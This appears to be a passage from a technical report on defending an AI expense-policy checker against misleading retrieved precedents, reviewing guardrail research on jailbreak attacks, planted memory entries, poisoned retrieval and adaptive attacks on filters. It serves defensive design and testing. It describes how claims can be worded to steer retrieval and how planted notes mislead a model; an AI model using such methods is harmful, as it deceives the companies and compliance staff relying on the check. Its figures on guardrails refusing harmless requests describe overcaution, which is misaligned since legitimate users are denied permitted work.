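The operator can make the model check whether each retrieved precedent applies, instead of asking it not to be swayed by similar ones. The policy lists the decisive facts. The model records the value of each fact for the claim and for each precedent, and quotes the words that support it. Ordinary software then discards every precedent with a value that is unknown or differs from the claim's.

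For the hospital claim, the decisive fact is whether the recipient works for a state-run body. The model records "yes" for the claim and "no" for each of the four clinics, so the software discards all four approvals. The checker then applies the rule alone and refuses the claim. This comparison can use the full text of both cases, unlike a field that an extractor fills in before the search.

The list of facts to compare has to come from the policy. If the model chose its own facts, it could note that the claim and the approvals all involve a contract review, a basket and a modest price, which is true but irrelevant. The model should also make the comparison before it gives a verdict, because if it has already decided to approve, it may pick facts that justify the decision.

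*Cordon-MAS* (2026) applies a related idea to poisoned documents by converting retrieved text into structured claims before any AI agent can act on it. This removes the persuasive wording of a planted text. An expense checker could likewise reduce a planted note to the statement that the gift ban has lapsed. The statement would still be false, so the checker would have to verify it against the current policy. A limited search found no measurement of how reliably models match decisive facts between a claim and a precedent.

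### Membrane's two-sided memory

In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a relevance check into a guardrail's memory and tested it. The guardrail screens requests for jailbreaks, which are rewordings meant to make a model do something it would normally refuse. Each memory entry, called a cell, pairs the conditions that make a request unsafe with the conditions under which a similar request is safe. It also records the attack strategy, the requested action and the intended harm. For agents that use tools, the cell includes a rule for when the action is permitted.

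In an expense checker, the unsafe side of a cell might describe a gift to someone who works for a state-run body, and the safe side the same gift to someone at a private company. A request worded like past approvals would retrieve the whole cell, so the sender could not retrieve the safe side alone. If the two sides were stored as separate cases, the search might return only one of them.

For each request, Membrane finds candidate cells by cosine similarity. A language model, the critic, labels each one "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply", and Membrane drops those labelled "does not apply". The same model then uses the remaining cells to classify the request as safe or unsafe. New cells come from pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The model chooses whether to create, update or delete a cell and writes its text, while ordinary code rejects malformed and duplicate entries.

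Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and 320 harmless counterparts they created. The table compares it with GuardReasoner, a fine-tuned guardrail, and RAD, an earlier guardrail with a memory. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests answered, then the share of harmless requests refused.

| Attack | Membrane | GuardReasoner | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
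| Repeated refinement (PAIR) | 16.0% / 4.1% | 21.3% / 6.9% | 36.9% / 3.8% |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 22.3% / 6.1% | 30.9% / 6.9% | 45.9% / 3.4% |
| Branching search for wordings (TAP) | 8.2% / 4.9% | 29.1% / 6.9% | 30.0% / 3.1% |
| Nested instructions (ReNeLLM) | 0.3% / 4.1% | 60.6% / 6.9% | 11.3% / 3.1% |
| Altered characters (FlipAttack) | 0.0% / 3.8% | 7.8% / 6.9% | 31.3% / 2.8% |
| Self-improving strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 20.5% / 2.9% | 19.1% / 7.2% | 60.6% / 4.4% |

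Membrane did best against attacks that disguise the text and worse against fluent rewording, which is closer to a steered claim. The gap was wider on AgentHarm, a set of tasks for agents with tools, where Membrane admitted 53.2% of the harmful tasks under persuasive rewording, 44.3% under repeated refinement and 42.8% under self-improving strategies. It refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, compared with 27% to 85% for the other guards.

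The two-sided criteria mainly protected legitimate requests. When Choi and colleagues removed them from the agent version, false refusals rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, while the share of harmful tasks admitted fell from 25.9% to 19.4%. Removing the critic raised that share to 28.9%. An operator who adopts cells with these criteria can therefore expect fewer false refusals, but not necessarily fewer harmful tasks admitted.

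#### Planted cells

Choi and colleagues also planted cells that presented harmful requests as safe. Even when 20% of cells were planted and the attacker could write directly into the memory, the share of harmful requests the guard admitted stayed at 2.1%. They attribute this to the guard treating retrieved cells as context without authority over the verdict.

Another possible explanation is that the search rarely returned the planted cells. They made up at most 6.7% of the results, so the guard seldom had one in its input when it judged a request. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the guard behaves when it does receive a misleading precedent. Cells planted with the opposite aim, to make the guard refuse harmless requests, raised false refusals from 10.8% to 32.1%, although the search returned them only slightly more often. The guard apparently followed strict precedents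 more readily than lenient ones, as Class-RAG's classifier did when its labels were reversed.

When unreviewed cells carried a tenth of the normal weight in the search, no planted cells appeared in the results. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the guard's instructions and writes cells to exploit the safe side.

### Deciding with and without precedents

The operator can also measure how much the precedents influence the decision on each claim by having the model decide once from the claim and the rule, and again with the precedents added.

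| Verdict from the rule alone | Verdict with precedents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Approve | Approve | Pay |
| Refuse | Approve | Send to a person |
| Approve | Refuse | Send to a person |

For the public-hospital claim, the model refuses under the rule alone and approves after reading the four approvals, so a compliance officer decides.

This arrangement gives a simple bound. Let *A*₀ be the event that the model approves a forbidden claim without precedents, and *A*₁ the event that it approves with them. The checker pays automatically only if both occur, so

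$$P(A_0\cap A_1)\le P(A_0)$$

Precedents, however misleading, cannot raise the rate of automatic wrongful payments above the model's rate without them, but they can still mislead the officer. A sender can also try to word the claim so that the model approves it under the rule alone, which attacks the model rather than the search.

The comparison undoes part of the benefit of retrieval, because it also escalates claims where a good precedent corrects a mistake. CaseLaw would need an extra component for this comparison, since it produces no verdict without precedents.

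### Judging each precedent separately

A model that reads all its precedents together can draw a conclusion that none of them supports alone. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, prevents this by giving the model one retrieved document at a time and then combining the separate answers. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), the method is proven to keep answers accurate despite a limited number of malicious documents, even if the attacker knows the defence.

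Suppose the search returns four precedents refusing gifts to public hospitals and one planted note saying that the ban has lapsed. The model judges the claim five times, each time with the rule and one of these items. If it approves the claim when given the note but rejects it when given each refusal, the claim fails by four verdicts to one. Separate rounds also hinder the attack that splits a false permission between two entries, because no round contains both.

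Steering breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. If all five items are genuine approvals of gifts to private clinics, every round contains a misleading precedent. Suppose each round wrongly approves with probability *q*, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong with probability

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}q^i(1-q)^{5-i}$$

If each round is wrong with probability *q* = 0.3, a majority vote of five independent rounds is wrong about 16% of the time, so voting helps. For *q* = 0.6, the vote is wrong about 68% of the time, so voting increases the error rate. Real rounds share a model and a claim, so their errors will tend to coincide and voting will change the error rate less in either direction.

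*PRA-RAG* (2026), which proposes its own method with a provable guarantee, criticises RobustRAG for the amount of computation it needs and the difficulty of combining answers. Combining answers is easier in a policy check, which only has to count approvals and refusals, but five precedents still require five judgments. *Cordon-MAS* criticises RobustRAG because each round still exposes the model to the raw, possibly poisoned text.

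Another successor, *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), filters documents based on contradictions between them. That would not expose a misleading approval, since an approved gift to a private clinic does not contradict a refused gift to a public one. Adding more layers may not help either. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) warns that layers which all examine the retrieved set as a whole share a failure mode and do not provide independent protection. This would apply to a consistency filter followed by a model that reads all the surviving approvals together.

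### Fixed limits outside the model

The operator can enforce some rules without the model's judgment. For example, the payment software could block any automatic payment for a gift if the recipient's employer appears in a register of public bodies. This would stop the 45-euro claim even if the model had approved it based on a hundred precedents. The software should identify the employer from the company's supplier records, because a sender could write a misleading name on the claim.

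Such limits work for conditions that software can test, like an amount, a register entry or a missing receipt. They would help little with CaseLaw's posts, where the violation may depend on sarcasm or an implied insult.

Fixed limits can also become outdated. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places an explicit permission policy outside the model that carries out tasks, but lets the system revise the policy from experience. Across 1,024 tasks, 28.4% ended unsafely when all the safety components stayed fixed, compared with 18.0% when the system could revise its prompt, memory, skills, permissions and use of the guard. Task success rose from 43.8% to 75.2%. These figures cover all the components together, so they do not isolate the effect of the permission policy. The experiment also used official feedback, whereas in a company, employees who contest refusals could push a self-revising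 policy towards leniency. The gift limit is therefore safer if only compliance staff can change it.

### Sending claims to a person

Several of these defences send cases to a human reviewer, so whether they are practical depends on how many cases need review. Suppose the company receives 10,000 claims a month, 100 of which break the policy, and reviews any claim whose verdict changes when the precedents are removed. If verdicts changed as often as in the guardrail study by She and colleagues, reviewers would see about 14% of the legitimate claims (roughly 1,400) and 11% of the forbidden ones (about 11).

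That makes roughly 1,400 claims, or 70 hours of work at three minutes each. Eight or nine of them would be forbidden claims that the model had refused until it read the added text. The estimate is rough because the harmless queries in that study were chosen to sound dangerous and the passages were not precedents.

The company could review only the claims where precedents turn a refusal into an approval, and let the refusal stand where they turn an approval into a refusal. Reviews would fall to about 930, but about 460 legitimate claims would be refused because of the precedents.

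A policy check can also send a claim to a person when the model's confidence is low. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* measured what would remain if the model Jev decided only cases with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Jev received retrieved precedents in all three settings.

| Content | Decided automatically | Correct among those | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts | 71.9% | 94.3% | 28.1% |
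| Comments from six large Reddit communities | 45.0% | 79.5% | 55.0% |
| Reddit test set across all communities | 41.0% | 67.6% | 59.0% |

On Reddit, a decision counted as correct only if it also named the right rule. The cut-off helped in every setting, but more than half of the Reddit comments would still need human review.

The model's confidence may be a poor guide to whether a claim was crafted to retrieve favourable precedents. Such a claim resembles ordinary approved claims, and four agreeing precedents could make the model more confident in a wrong verdict. Running the check with and without the precedents would at least show their influence. The reviewer should also see the rule and the recipient's employer before the retrieved approvals, which might otherwise sway the decision.

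### What the check loses by distrusting precedents

An operator could avoid misleading precedents by ignoring all precedents, but would lose much of their benefit. Two employees with equivalent claims might get different verdicts, and a correction by compliance staff would have no effect until someone rewrote the rule.

Tests of CaseLaw suggest how much accuracy is lost without retrieved cases. When Lu and colleagues gave a language model only the written policy, it assigned the right risk level to 50.7% of the high-risk posts. The same base model reached 67.8% with similar past cases. After the policy changed, the model with the outdated cases still had higher precision and recall at every risk level than the model with the current policy and no cases. Most of the old cases were still valid.

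Precedents also reduced false alarms under Facebook's hate-speech policy. The last column of the table follows from the accuracy and recall that *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* reports for Jev.

| Material in the input | Violating sentences flagged | Harmless sentences wrongly flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 98.2% | 68% |
| Rules and precedents | 96.5% | 52% |
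| Precedents only | 90.3% | 39% |

Adding precedents to the rules cut false alarms by about a quarter but nearly doubled the share of violations missed, from 1.8% to 3.5%. Using precedents without the rules reduced false alarms further and increased missed violations further. On comments from the six large Reddit communities, adding precedents raised the share of violating comments for which Jev identified the right rule from 37.1% to 62.3%, and barely changed its results on compliant comments.

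A sender could exploit the version with precedents only, because that version could choose only between "no rules broken" and rules that appeared among the retrieved violations. If all the retrieved cases were harmless, "no rules broken" was the only possible answer, and the software returned it without consulting the model. An expense checker built this way would pay the hospital claim if the search returned only approvals. Keeping the full list of rules among the possible answers removes this shortcut.

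In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that any attempt to let less harm through must reduce usefulness, block more safe content or add delay. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails. This seems too strong as a universal law, because Membrane made fewer errors of both kinds than GuardReasoner under five of the six attacks. However, the trade-off is hard to avoid within a single check that has an adjustable cut-off.

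Updating Membrane quickly helped it block more attacks, but it also refused more harmless tasks. In a test on AgentHarm, Choi and colleagues left persuasively reworded attacks out of its initial memory, then let it learn from a stream of them. The share of harmful tasks it admitted fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while the share of harmless tasks it refused rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

### Testing the whole chain

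A useful test needs pairs of claims that are identical except for one decisive fact, such as whether a hospital is public or private. The check gets credit for a pair only if it refuses the forbidden claim and approves the permitted one. A check that refused everything would therefore get no credit, even though it would be right on half of the claims.

Reddit's comments come in pairs, with one violating and one compliant comment from the same discussion. On the test set across all communities, Jev was right 58.3% of the time with precedents only and 53.6% of the time with rules and precedents. But with precedents only, it named the right rule for just 26.5% of the violating comments, so it solved at most 26.5% of the pairs.

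The tester should record the search results separately from the verdict. In one run, the tester submits each forbidden claim through the normal form and logs whether its wording brought up lenient precedents. In another, the tester bypasses the search and gives the model lenient precedents, then strict ones, then unrelated text of similar length. If the system refuses a claim worded to steer the search, these runs show whether the search didn't return lenient precedents or the model refused the claim despite them. Only a count of payments approved after every later check measures actual bypasses.

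Defences also need to be evaluated claim by claim. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compare answers to the same queries from clean and poisoned collections, each with and without a defence. They found that defences which prevented some attacks could also introduce the attacker's answer where it had not appeared before. Suppose 20 of 100 forbidden claims pass without a defence and 10 pass with it. The defence may have stopped 10, or it may have stopped 14 and let through 4 that the check used to refuse. The totals are the same in both cases, so the operator needs the paired results for each claim to spot the 4 new failures.

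A small test with no bypasses is also weak evidence. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest bypass rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 attempts this is about 3%, which could still mean three successful claims in every hundred.

Finally, testers should know the defence and try to defeat it. Published results of such adaptive tests vary widely. In *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), attacks designed to evade a filter based on the model's attention succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most, more often than existing attacks on the same filter. The test used only 20 queries per dataset, and earlier attacks had already worked on most of them against an undefended system.

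The tailored attack in *ReliabilityRAG* gained much less. When the malicious document was ranked 25th, the attack got past the filter for 12.6% of queries, compared with 12.3% for the ordinary attack, and the tailored text did less harm when it got through. An attacker may have to make a planted text less persuasive to keep it from contradicting the other documents. A sender who steers the search towards genuine approvals does not have to make this trade-off.

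*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) proposes a defence called RAGDefender and tests it against attackers who change the vocabulary and sentence structure of planted texts to evade it. The same variations succeeded against RobustRAG, a rival defence, 73% to 80% of the time, though RAGDefender's developers ran that comparison. RobustRAG's guarantee applies only to a limited number of malicious documents, so it does not cover every attack.

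All these tests used planted documents in question answering. To test the expense checker, a tester would also have to rewrite the claims, knowing what a sender would know about past approvals and resubmitting as often as the company allows. The tester should rewrite the matching permitted claims in the same way, because a defence that stopped steered claims by refusing every elaborate description would also refuse honest employees who write at length.
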